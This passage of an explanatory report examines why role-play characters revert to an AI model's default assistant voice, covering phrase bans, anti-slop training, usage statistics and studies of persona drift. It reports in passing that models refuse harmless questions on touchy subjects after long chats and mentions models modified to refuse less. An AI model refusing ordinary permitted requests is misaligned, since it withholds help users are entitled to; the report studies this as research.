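
The difference was bigger in long stories, which are closer to role-play. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded stories of about 30,000 tokens written over many turns. The untreated Gemma scored 51.3, the FTPO versions 47.5 to 52.3, and the DPO versions 26.9 to 36.6.

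The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, which has a setting that limits how far training can change the model. With that setting ten times higher and a list of 1,000 patterns, the DPO-trained model lost less than 1% of its writing quality. But it then suppressed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO.

The method suppressed 89% of a 1,000-pattern list on Mistral Small. Llama 3.3 70B became repetitive under the same treatment, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which suppressed 66%.

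### Near-synonyms and new favourites

These suppression figures count only the phrases on the list. Sukino noticed that when "shivers" is blocked, the model writes "jolts" instead. Sukino's longer ban, on "sent shive", doesn't change the scene or the model's writing habits, so the model may still describe someone trembling in other words.

The study of character names measured something very similar, which its researchers call the balloon effect. The 20 forbidden names nearly vanished when the prompt included the ban list, but other names partly replaced them. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber without the list, and it named 44 characters Hemlock with it. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but it named 78 of them Zorvath when the prompt listed names to avoid.

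The new names were also stranger. In the English stories, the share of names found in a US register of first names fell from 52% to 20%.

Across the models, however, names outside the original favourites made up for only about a sixth of the repetition that the list removed. If phrases behave like names, a user who bans "shivers" will probably get some "jolts", but fewer than the shivers they replace. Nobody has tested this. The researchers predict that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", but they leave the experiment to future work.

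Training has the same weakness. The researchers tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO, and its favourite name was still Tiber, which it gave to 47 characters. When they added a ban list, it named 51 characters Fitzwilliam. The trained model used the most common English story openers about half as often as the original model, but the top Spanish opener did not change, presumably because the training examples were in English. Paech and colleagues evidently expected new favourites to appear, since a comment in their configuration file describes extra rounds to catch slop that emerges after the first bans.

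The best strategy in the name study had the model write each story with placeholders for the names, then suggest five sets of names and estimate how probable each was. Software then chose a set, avoiding names that had become common in earlier stories. The prompt itself didn't forbid anything. This cut repetition by 95%, compared with 89% for the placeholders and suggestions alone. The full strategy used about 3.3 times as many tokens as simply asking for a story. Phrases would be harder to handle this way because replacing one can force the model to rewrite the sentence, whereas a name can be replaced without changing the words around it.

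### What happens to Sir Hugh when "as an AI" is banned

If Sir Hugh began a reply with "As an AI", Sukino's ban would make the software go back to the start and generate another opening. The character card, the chat and the model would stay the same.

The effect of banning a phrase depends on what else the model was likely to write. In an invented example, "As an AI" has a 40% chance of opening a reply, other assistant-like openings have 45%, and openings in the voice of the knight, Sir Hugh, have 15%. Banning "As an AI" leaves the other two in the same proportion, so 75% of replies (45/60) open in the assistant's voice. A reply such as "I can't assess real river conditions, but I'm happy to continue our story!" avoids the banned phrase but is still an identity break. If the other assistant-like openings had only 10% and Sir Hugh's had 50%, the same ban would make 83% of replies open in his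 voice.

The ban could also help later in the chat, because the model would have one fewer example to imitate of a knight calling himself an AI. But it makes the problem harder to see, because anyone who measures slips by counting "as an AI" will get zero even if characters are still slipping.

None of these experiments measured whether a character's voice returned. Rana's model gave one-word answers, and the name study counted names and openers. Paech and colleagues' scoring sheet covered spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition and overall quality, so a fluent help-desk answer from Sir Hugh could pass. According to the model card for the trained Gemma, *gemma 3 12b it antislop*, the method targets overused words and phrases, "not stylistic or thematic slop". It therefore doesn't target stylistic habits such as weighing up several factors before crossing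 a river.

A direct test would be easy to run. Someone could generate 50 replies to the traveller's question with the ban on and 50 with it off, delete "As an AI" wherever it appeared, and ask readers who don't know which is which whether a knight or an assistant is speaking. If they choose the assistant equally often in both sets, the ban has removed the phrase without making the rest of the reply sound less like an assistant.

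## Which models role-players choose

Role-players who can't remove the assistant voice by editing replies, banning phrases or training the model can switch to another one. Many people claim that experienced role-players prefer base models, or models with only a little tuning, because these never learned to sound like an assistant. If so, the voice must be hard to remove, since these role-players give up more capable and convenient models to avoid it.

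The claim holds for a role-play fine-tune only if its maker started from a base model, because an instruct model has already been trained to act as an assistant. Users can also give the character card to a general assistant, such as Claude or DeepSeek, instead of a fine-tune.

### Makers who start from a base model

*StageHand-12B*, by DarwinAnim8or, states the case for base models most clearly. StageHand is an experimental role-play model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. DarwinAnim8or chose a base model partly to avoid "GPT-isms" and compares it to unshaped clay. The finished model reportedly doesn't understand being an assistant, except when it plays a character who is one. This may be exaggerated, since DarwinAnim8or also describes StageHand as a bit more usable as a true assistant than its predecessor.

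The model card for *Trouper-v2-12B* repeats the argument, with "fresh clay" this time. It is by the same maker, so the two cards amount to one person's opinion. Neither model has many users. Hugging Face listed three downloads in a month for StageHand and 237 for Trouper V2, compared with 4,087 for a popular fine-tune by TheDrummer. (These figures leave out compressed copies that other people host.)

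Starting from a base model also doesn't prevent assistant-voice leakage if an assistant writes the training examples. Mistral Medium, a commercial chat model, generated Trouper V2's training conversations. Trouper's characters think privately before they speak, and in those thoughts the model sometimes calls the other character "the user". DarwinAnim8or blames the training data and reports that the phrase never reaches the visible reply. The phrase is still out of character, and it probably didn't come from Trouper's base model.

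Trouper's first version had a different fault. A guarded character might shower a stranger with affection in the opening exchange. DarwinAnim8or attributes this to thin character cards and training examples that didn't teach pacing, but a user could easily have blamed it on an assistant's eagerness to please.

DarwinAnim8or reports that the first Trouper scored 11.46 on a tool that measures stock prose, where lower is better. The second Trouper's score is still listed as "TBD". Human writing scored 10.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.5 and Mistral Nemo, from the same family as Trouper's base model, scored 54.4. Training evidently can remove much of the stock prose. To show that the base model is responsible for the low score, DarwinAnim8or would have to train Nemo's instruct version on the same examples and compare the two.

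Other makers who want less stock prose start from an assistant model. In *Brightmere-8B*, 0xA50C1A1 describes fine-tuning Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Instruct on a small set of synthetic text and human-written stories to reduce slop. So people who train models to avoid GPT-isms don't all think they have to remove the assistant training first.

### Less positivity as a selling point

Some model makers advertise a change in tone. In *Cydonia 24B v2.1*, TheDrummer describes training Mistral Small further to improve its prose, make it more creative and "tone down positivity". Forced positivity is similar to the assistant voice but not identical, since a story can have a relentlessly happy ending without sounding like an assistant.

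TheDrummer, who also compiled the phrase list for UnslopNemo, later accepted more positivity in return for other improvements. For Cydonia 24B v4.3, Drummer (the name on the newer cards) announces "much better roleplay", warns that the model might refuse or be more positive, then repeats that the role-play is much better. This suggests that Drummer doesn't think users care most about escaping the assistant.

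The same card lists nine qualities that Drummer's users often want. One covers refusals, corporate ethics and how the model sees itself and the user, and another covers forced positivity in its language. The other seven include imagination, knowledge, formatting and following instructions. Testers quoted on the card mostly praise the model's memory, initiative and handling of character details. One ran a group chat with a stubborn character, an obedient one and a shy one, and found that each kept their own way of speaking. Using several contrasting characters tests for persona regression better than using one, but Drummer chose which comments to print.

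The praise Drummer selected for the model card of Rocinante X 12B, released in January 2026, includes a complaint about stock prose that training had not removed. One tester found "a good amount of gpt-isms" and was thoroughly sick of "it's not just x, it's y", but still thought the model might be the best of its size.

### The paper behind the clay

Both of DarwinAnim8or's cards cite *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025). West and Potts compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's own instruct model. The other three used a public training recipe called Tulu, either in full or stopped partway.

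When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's larger instruct model chose it most of the time. The base models came much closer to an even spread, although they also chose 7 more often than any other number. Post-training seems to have strengthened a bias the base models already had.

The models then played rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. A perfectly random player would win and lose equally often. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost more often than it won, by 15 percentage points, and the post-trained versions did so by 21.3 to 50.1 points. In a hide-and-seek game, where a perfect hider would finish about 71 points ahead, the same base model finished 51 points ahead. The best post-trained version finished 6.2 points ahead, and the worst finished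 38 points behind.

These results fit complaints that regenerated replies barely differ. It is less clear what they imply about character, because a good character is predictable in some respects. Sir Hugh, for example, should be blunt every time, so a model that picked his temperament as evenly as it picked numbers would play him badly.

The poetry test is more relevant. West and Potts had three of the larger models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they entered five poems per model in a contest. Paid readers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or personal preference. The table shows how many contests each model's best poem won.

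| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's instruct model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Full Tulu recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally good, the base model would have a one-in-three chance of winning each contest. It would then win all four originality contests about once in 81 attempts, so its four wins are fairly convincing. It would lose all four pleasantness contests about one time in five, and its one win out of four for preference is roughly what equal models would produce.

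Looking only at the winning poems also makes the base model seem better than it usually is. When West and Potts ranked all 15 poems in a contest by preference, the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5, where 8 would be average. Its typical poem was therefore less popular than average, though its best could compete. Role-players read typical replies, unless they are willing to keep swiping until they get a good one.

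West and Potts, whose paper is cited in favour of base models, found that readers recognised the originality of those models' poems but didn't generally prefer them. Across the contests, preference had practically no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest positive one with pleasantness (0.34). Role-players may care more about originality than these readers did, but West and Potts didn't ask any role-players, and none of their tests gave a model a character to play.

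The set-up also hid a likely weakness, because West and Potts kept generating until they had 20 poems of the right length on each topic and discarded the failed attempts. The poems were also only four lines long, which is too short for a model to get stuck in a loop.

### Raw base models in a long story

Hobbyists who tried base models for fiction mainly had trouble with repetition. In a 2023 discussion, a person who used models for stories and *Dungeons & Dragons* characters complained that tuned models kept producing happy endings and clichés. This person switched to base models and presented the task as a book to continue, but Llama 2 70B soon repeated the same sentence or structure and seemed worse than the tuned models.

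Someone who replied agreed that the raw versions of Llama 2 70B and another base model, Yi-34B, were poor. They preferred the first Llama, although it sometimes started writing Python code for no reason. They also thought Llama 2's base models weren't really raw, because the models recognised instructions and already had refusals in them. Researchers have since found traces of the default assistant persona in base models too. This is only two people's experience of old models, and different sampling settings might have helped. But it shows that a user could dislike the assistant style, try a base model to avoid it, and find the base model worse.

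NovelAI's own models, which have no training on the instruct format, are a commercial alternative to a raw base model. The community guide *aicg meta* lists them as not intended for chat and not recommended, though it suggests that people who already pay for NovelAI's image generator might experiment with them. In a role-play, the model must stop after the character's line and let the user answer. Some of what role-players value in a character model is a skill it learned as an assistant, because instruct training thoroughly teaches this turn-taking, which books never require.

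### What experienced users recommend

In January 2026, Sukino's index called Claude "widely regarded as the best roleplaying experience you can get" and Gemini 3 Pro arguably the new best premium model. For people on a budget, it recommended DeepSeek first, then GLM and Kimi K2, from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. All of these are post-trained models, and Sukino recommended them despite believing that companies build language models as work assistants.

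Sukino also lists 22 popular models to run at home, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each is listed with an instruct template, so none is a raw base model. You can't tell from the template what a hobbyist started from, since StageHand uses one too. Sukino warns that cheap and even free online models now outperform anything an ordinary user can run, and recommends home models mainly to people who want privacy or dislike usage limits.

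Marinara, a second guide writer, reached much the same conclusion in a personal top ten published in *Marinara's LLM Hub* in August 2025. General assistants took the first nine places, led by ChatGPT-4o and then Claude Opus 4. Tenth place went to Marinara's own role-play model, which Marinara called old, small and an "obligatory shill".

Marinara also listed the models' weaknesses. ChatGPT-4o was "unusable" without one set of rules to edit its output and another to change the probability of particular tokens. Gemini 2.5 kept echoing the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 was very passive. Echoing and passivity might both come from the assistant persona. Marinara still preferred correcting a clever assistant's output to using a model without an assistant's habits.

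These two writers have tried many more models than most people, but two people's recommendations can't show what most role-players use. *Models and Features You Use for Roleplaying with AI*, which Marinara wrote as spicy_marinara, invites role-players to fill in an anonymous survey on this question but gives no results. Without them, the best evidence of what ordinary users choose is the traffic they generate.

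### What OpenRouter's 52% measures

OpenRouter gives people access to hundreds of models through one account, and many role-players connect SillyTavern to it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and reported that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download.

This doesn't support the claim about base models, because "open-weight" only means that the company has released the model's weights. DeepSeek's chat models, for example, have open weights and full post-training. The 52% also covers only open models' traffic. Those models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so role-play on them was about 17% of the total.

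The 52% figure depends on an automatic label. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier examined at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. With SillyTavern's default layout, those characters would contain the system prompt and the start of the character card, so the classifier had a good chance of recognising a role-play. The role-play category combined role-playing games, adult material and creative dialogue, and nearly 60% of its tokens fell under role-playing games. Most of the analyses excluded prompts that fitted no category, so 52% may be a share of the labelled traffic only.

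Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of users, because a front-end resends the whole context with every message. If a chat's context averages 8,000 tokens, 100 replies use 800,000 tokens of input, even if the user typed only a few thousand words. One enthusiast can use more tokens than hundreds of people who each ask a single question. But coding requests are usually even longer, often over 20,000 tokens, so role-play's lead over programming on open models would probably be larger if measured in requests.

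Role-players used closed models as well as open ones. In May 2025, closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 42%, while open models from outside China had 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models. (A caption in the study describes Chinese and non-Chinese open models as roughly level, which doesn't fit those percentages.) The shift towards open models was large, but both groups consisted mostly of post-trained models.

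DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, more than twice as many as any other open-weight family. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up over two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic. Qwen, another Chinese family, came second, but programming made up 40% to 60% of its tokens. Both developers post-train their models and release the weights, so neither open weights nor a lack of assistant training explains why role-players used DeepSeek so much more.

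Aubakirova and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's data doesn't include models that people run on their own computers. This is a serious gap, because hobbyists' fine-tunes are mostly made for home use. Someone who runs StageHand at home every evening wouldn't appear in the data. The study can show that post-trained models dominate role-play on OpenRouter, but not how many people have left for something else.

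### SillyTavern users in late 2026

A more recent count covers SillyTavern alone. OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* lists the ten models that its users sent the most tokens through in the month to early December 2026. Grouped by family, they come out as follows:

| Family | Models in the top ten | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 84.0 |
| GLM | 3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini | 2 | 60.4 |
| MiMo, from Xiaomi | 1 | 15.4 |
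| Claude | 1 | 12.8 |

All ten are general post-trained models, not base models or role-play fine-tunes. However, few hobbyists' fine-tunes were candidates. RoleCall Studios, which runs a role-play benchmark with blind human votes, tests only models available through OpenRouter and is still looking for a service that hosts many of them. Voters judge how well models stay in character over a whole scene, so the benchmark could one day settle whether fine-tunes do this better than general models, but it doesn't include most fine-tunes yet.

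SillyTavern's users are also a minority. In OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* of May 2026, Janitor AI, a platform where people create and chat with characters, accounted for 31.2 billion tokens and SillyTavern for 8.53 billion. SillyTavern users tinker with settings more than others do, so they are the most likely to try a base model. If even they mostly choose assistant models, a preference for base models must be rare on OpenRouter.

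### Price

DeepSeek's low price may explain its popularity. Sukino calls it the best value for money and estimates that two dollars might last a few months. In November 2026, the model at the top of SillyTavern's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, cost $0.036 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 for input and $20 for output.

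Suppose a user generates 1,000 replies of 300 tokens each, with 20,000 tokens of context every time. That is 20 million tokens of input and 0.3 million of output:

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $0.72 | $0.15 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80.00 | $6.00 | $86.00 |

Actual bills would be lower because many providers charge less for unchanged context, but the price gap is about a hundredfold. People who keep using Opus at that price must strongly prefer it.

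The DeepSeek model at the top of the list of SillyTavern's favourites processed three and a half times as many tokens as Opus, which came tenth. With the mix of input and output in the example, DeepSeek's tokens would have cost about $1,900 and Opus's about $54,000. So SillyTavern users probably spent far more on Opus than on the top model. OpenRouter warns that its rankings measure neither users nor spending.

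People may choose DeepSeek over Claude because it costs less, but price can't explain why they would choose either over a free model on their own computer, so they must be getting something else from the hosted models.

### Permissiveness

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models because they have fewer content filters. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't read the chats and didn't ask anyone why they chose a model.

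Other evidence suggests that role-players care about permissiveness but don't choose models on that alone. Sukino thinks xAI's Grok is probably the least censored model but calls it very hit-or-miss, and no Grok model appears in SillyTavern's top ten. Two Gemini models do, although Google cuts off replies that its safety checks flag. In Marinara's ranking, the top two models had a little censorship, and the four with none came third, sixth, ninth and tenth.

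A model's permissiveness is hard to separate from its assistant voice, because a refusal in the middle of a scene often breaks character too. A user who leaves a model over its refusals may be leaving over leakage without calling it that. Providers can also cause these interruptions. Sukino warns that Anthropic may add safety instructions to requests from accounts it has flagged, after which Claude may start writing that it will continue the story ethically. This sounds like the assistant persona, but the immediate cause is text the user never saw.

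### Memory and intelligence

In *Feedback*, a post on Google's developer forum, a long-term SillyTavern user says role-players like Gemini for its broad knowledge, literary quality and million-token context. The user also asks Google to refine Gemini's safety filters for fiction, so they chose the model despite those filters.

All the leading hosted models on OpenRouter's role-play page in November 2026 accept about a million tokens, so context size no longer distinguishes them. For models run at home on a graphics card with 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory, Sukino suggests starting with a context of only 16,384 tokens. A character run at home may therefore lose its opening scene and example messages on the first evening, while a hosted one can keep them for months. However, the full advertised context isn't always usable. Marinara found that Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 both struggled above 32,000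 tokens.

Home models are also much smaller. Sukino puts the limit for a 24-gigabyte graphics card at about 24 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, of which it uses a small part at a time. A more intelligent model is better at keeping track of a scene, such as remembering who is holding the lantern. It may also be better at voice, since playing a fourteenth-century knight requires working out what such a man would know and care about. Sukino cautions that bigger models are not necessarily better writers.

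Some choices do seem to be about style. Sukino recommends Kimi K2 as a refreshing change, although it isn't as smart as DeepSeek. But three GLM models are in SillyTavern's top ten even though Sukino finds GLM's writing, while good and creative, full of clichés and prone to melodrama. Their users either don't mind the clichés or think the low price makes up for them.

Role-players who pick Claude may be putting up with the assistant voice because the model is intelligent, or they may have found a prompt that suppresses the voice, so their choice doesn't show that the voice is weak. It does limit how much the voice can be bothering people. Many still use Claude, although a hundredfold price difference and a free alternative at home should have driven nearly everybody away if the voice ruined most scenes.

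### When a small model can't hold a character

Less capable models may also slip into the assistant voice because they can't hold a persona. *SmolLM2-135M-Heretic-RP*, by Felladrin, describes a role-play model with 135 million parameters, about a ninetieth of StageHand's size. Felladrin started from a small instruct model already modified to refuse less, then trained it on role-play. The resulting model still answers "as a generic assistant given a persona it cannot hold", and it drops traits stated in the character description. Felladrin attributes this to the model's limited capacity and says no sampling setting can fix it.

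If that is right, refusing and sounding like an assistant are separate behaviors, and removing a model's refusals could leave its assistant voice intact. A villain played by such a model might agree to any crime and still end his reply with an offer of further help. People who pick an "uncensored" model to escape the assistant voice may therefore still encounter it.

The evidence has a flaw, though, because about a third of the documents used in the role-play training taught the model to be an assistant. Of the 26,738 documents that Felladrin assembled, 14,871 came from role-play chats that Character.AI users had donated, 6,000 were ordinary assistant conversations, and 2,949 were exercises in following instructions. Felladrin added the assistant conversations so that the model wouldn't turn every chat into role-play. Even if the earlier procedure had removed the assistant's manner along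 with the refusals, this training could have put it back.

Felladrin also gives no rate for the fault. The card's measurements are of a different fault, in which the model writes the human's lines as well as its own. In six test scenes formatted as play scripts, the starting model did this five times and the finished model once. Neither model did it in six scenes in the chat format.

Two sample replies show how hard the assistant voice is to judge at this size. In the first, a visitor asks Iris, a cheerful librarian who hates being interrupted during tea, for a book about the old harbour. She replies that the harbour is one of her favourite places to read, and tells the visitor not to worry if they aren't sure what she means by "old". Felladrin thinks she stays in voice, but the reply could equally come from a friendly assistant, because a cheerful librarian and a helpful chatbot say many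 of the same things. A gate sergeant who never bends the rules is a better test. He glares at the visitor and refuses to give way, although his reply ends with an unexplained "Just come back!"

Limited capacity could explain why a tiny model stops playing Iris, but not why it turns into a generic assistant rather than a generic librarian or a source of nonsense. The model presumably falls back on whatever it learned most thoroughly, which for an instruct model is the assistant. If so, a small model and a large one could have equally strong default personas, and the small one would show its default more often because it fails to stay in character more often.

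Felladrin's recipe could test this if someone ran it on several models. Training the plain base version of SmolLM2 on the role-play chats alone would show how a small model fails when it has had no assistant training. If its replies as Iris turned into vague narration, that would mean the small model loses the character because it lacks capacity, and that the assistant voice comes from post-training. Repeating the original recipe on a model a hundred times larger would show whether the assistant voice disappears once a model is able to stay in character. If the larger model could describe Iris's temper accurately but still answered like an assistant, that would be much stronger evidence of persona regression than any result from a 135-million-parameter model.

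## Controlled tests of characters reverting to the assistant

Download counts and token totals show which models role-players tolerate, but measuring what happens to a character over a long chat requires running the chat and scoring it. Three studies come close to doing this, although none of them used role-players' own chats. Two of the studies seem to disagree, because characters gradually turn into the assistant in one, while the assistant gradually turns into something else in the other.

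### Eight characters and a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran the longest test. They took seven instruct models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each one play eight characters from film and television, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the vampire Lestat. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role and not to reveal that it was an AI, even if asked. (HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, got the same order, though he has nothing to hide.)

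The models played each character in two kinds of conversation, interviews and tasks, both over 100 rounds long. A round is one message and one reply. The interviews asked about childhood memories, favourite books and dream holidays. The task conversations used questions that real people had typed into chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The models also had both kinds of conversation with no character assigned, which showed how the plain assistant would answer.

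The researchers call their method dialogue conditioning. Suppose they want to put 272 questions about Gaston's life to him after 56 rounds of talk. Holding a new conversation for each question would take 15,232 rounds. Instead they hold one long conversation, save it and cut it off after round 56. They add a test question, score the answer, throw the answer away and return to the same cut for the next question. Each conversation gets ten cuts, at rounds

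k_i = ⌊i · t / 9⌋, for i = 0 to 9

where t is the total number of rounds. For a conversation of 102 rounds, the cuts fall after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. Every cut gets the same test questions, so if Gaston answers them worse at a later cut, the longer history must be responsible.

A second language model also scored the replies in the long conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and in-character consistency. The consistency score falls when a character mentions being a language model, so it detects identity breaks. A register leak would lower the style score.

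| What they measured | Task conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for replies within the conversation | Below the starting level from round 7, with no recovery | Below the starting level only in the final rounds |
| Test questions about the character | Worse at every later cut | Worse at every later cut |
| Personality profile | Moves towards the plain assistant's, and further than in interviews | Moves towards the plain assistant's |

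From round 14 on, replies in the task conversations also scored significantly lower than replies in the interviews. The gap remained when the researchers compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens.

The best evidence of persona regression comes from word patterns. Software compared each character's opening-round answers with the plain assistant's and listed the patterns that told them apart, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and the combination of "As", "an" and "AI" for the assistant. As the conversations went on, the characters' patterns became rarer in their answers and the assistant's became more common. A general decline in the model's quality would explain the loss of "Magnificent" but not the gain of "As an AI". By the last round, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). That figure measures the drop in types of pattern, not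 the share of replies that sounded like the assistant.

Lost memory can't explain this, because the character's description was always in the context. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model could take at least 131,000. The description may still have had less influence later in a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that a model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation after it grows.

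Gemma 3 27B shows both kinds of leak when it plays the vampire Lestat. After 102 rounds of interview, it responds to a question about what kind of drug crack is with an identity break, replying that it is programmed to be "a safe and helpful AI assistant". After 102 rounds of tasks, its answer is a register leak, an orderly explanation that offers "a breakdown of what it is, how it works". More widely, the researchers found that harmless questions on touchy subjects met more outright refusals after interviews and more assistant-style explanations after tasks.

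Some refusals are in character rather than leaks of the assistant's voice. Asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Juno MacGuff, the sharp-tongued teenager from *Juno*, answers that she is "not some Disney character's personal assistant", which counts as refusing a harmless request.

### How far this bears out the users

The study supports users' reports that their characters gradually turn into an assistant over a long chat. It shows that the characters shift in a particular direction, toward the assistant, but it provides less evidence of how often role-players should expect this.

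Some of the task questions, such as "Who made you?", "What data can you access?" and "How is the weather today?", are easier to answer as a chatbot than as a vampire. The researchers shuffled the questions, so these can't explain the decline by themselves, but they would lower the scores throughout. The interviews are closer to role-play, though they still include questions few users would ask a character, such as what Lestat enjoys most about his job. Replies in the interviews held up until the last rounds.

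Nobody edited the replies, either. If a character slipped into the assistant voice in round 7, that reply stayed in the context for the next 95 rounds. The decline could therefore come from a persistent pull toward the assistant voice, or from a weak one that grows stronger as leaked replies build up in the context.

Scores on questions about the character fell less in larger models. In a regression across three size classes (small, large and Gemini), each step up reduced the drop by about 18 points. The drop was still significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Role-players on hosted services now mostly use newer models, so these figures probably overstate the drop they see.

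The judge is another possible weakness, though a minor one here. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's ratings of conversation replies, 64% matched exactly and 94% were within a point. Language models can be poor judges of role-play when they use their own standards. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives an example in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi and gets two possible replies. Twelve of 21 models preferred the reply in which the speaker said it was an artificial intelligence. Six of seven people preferred the one from a Jedi Master, and the seventh didn't choose. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave their judge a scoring guide that penalised replies like the first, which should have prevented most such mistakes.

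### An agent who lost his name

Gaston's description stayed in the context while the model drifted out of character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied what happens when the description is missing but the conversation remains.

The study began with an accident involving Paul, an always-on personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and chatted with its user on Discord. Between chats, an automated "heartbeat" message prompted Paul to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, the user said hello, and the model replied as if Paul were somebody else and denied that it could send messages on Discord.

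The model lost the Paul persona because the agent software sent the persona prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats gradually weakened the persona, but the failure did not recur in 46 tests with the persona prompt in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

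The main experiment compared sessions that had the persona prompt on every turn with sessions that had it only on the first. A human message arrived after one to 15 heartbeats. A session failed if the reply treated Paul as someone else, didn't reflect that it was on Discord, or contained the stock acknowledgement meant for heartbeats.

| Persona prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
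|---|---|---|
| Present on every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| First turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| First turn only | A human exchange full of Paul's personality | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored for the test message | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 recovered |

In 31 of the 37 failed sessions, the reply treated Paul as someone else. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. All ten sessions failed after a single heartbeat, and all ten failed after 15. The failure looks sudden, unlike Gaston's gradual decline.

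The third row supports Sukino's view of the chat history. One lively exchange was enough to keep Paul in character without any persona prompt, at least for the next message. Arguing usually failed, as Sukino would have predicted. When the user repeated the retort that had seemed to fix the original incident ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"), normal conversation resumed in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions.

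### Representing a persona and enacting it

Even those recoveries were mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul. The rest identified themselves as Claude, and some added that Paul was the bot's name. By comparison, all 17 agents that had kept their persona prompt throughout answered as Paul.

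Fraile Navarro distinguishes representing a persona from enacting it. A model represents Paul if information about Paul is available in its context, and enacts him if it speaks as Paul when it says "I". The recovered agents had all the information but spoke as someone else. Sir Hugh's register leak at the ford might be a milder case of this. The model answered the traveller like an adviser, but it could probably have written an accurate paragraph about Sir Hugh's temper just afterwards.

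The figures of 1 in 18 and 17 in 17 come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the human and model scorers disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision hardly matters. The answers that counted as successes matter more for role-players. All 17 controls claimed to be Paul but also mentioned the model behind him, in words like "Opus 4.5 under the hood", which would be an identity break if Sir Hugh said it.

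A larger problem is that the test left another prompt in place. When the persona prompt vanished, the agent software's own 27,000-character prompt stayed, and the identity that goes with that software is Claude. Fraile Navarro interprets "I'm Claude" as a return to the identity that the model learned in training, but the model was following the identity in its instructions instead of the one in its history. Repeating the test with an empty system prompt would show whether the trained default can displace Paul on its own. The study also covers only one model and one piece of software.

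SillyTavern sends the character card with every message, so its users are always in the condition where no session failed. For them, the result is reassuring about identity breaks in Opus 4.5, but nobody scored register leaks. The result is more directly relevant to hosted platforms, where a fault like Paul's could drop a character's description from resumed chats. Users would see only that the character had changed overnight, and they would naturally blame a new model or a filter.

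### Finding the Assistant Axis

Paul's case leaves open whether models have a trained default strong enough to make a character revert to the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a default inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and used each one to ask 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to discard replies that didn't play the role. While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over the remaining replies to get one list, or vector, for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

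The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's vector and the average of the role vectors:

A = v_assistant − (1/n) · (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)

Here r_1 to r_n are the vectors of the roles the model fully played. A reply's position on the axis is how far its average activations extend in the direction of A. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it plays the assistant.

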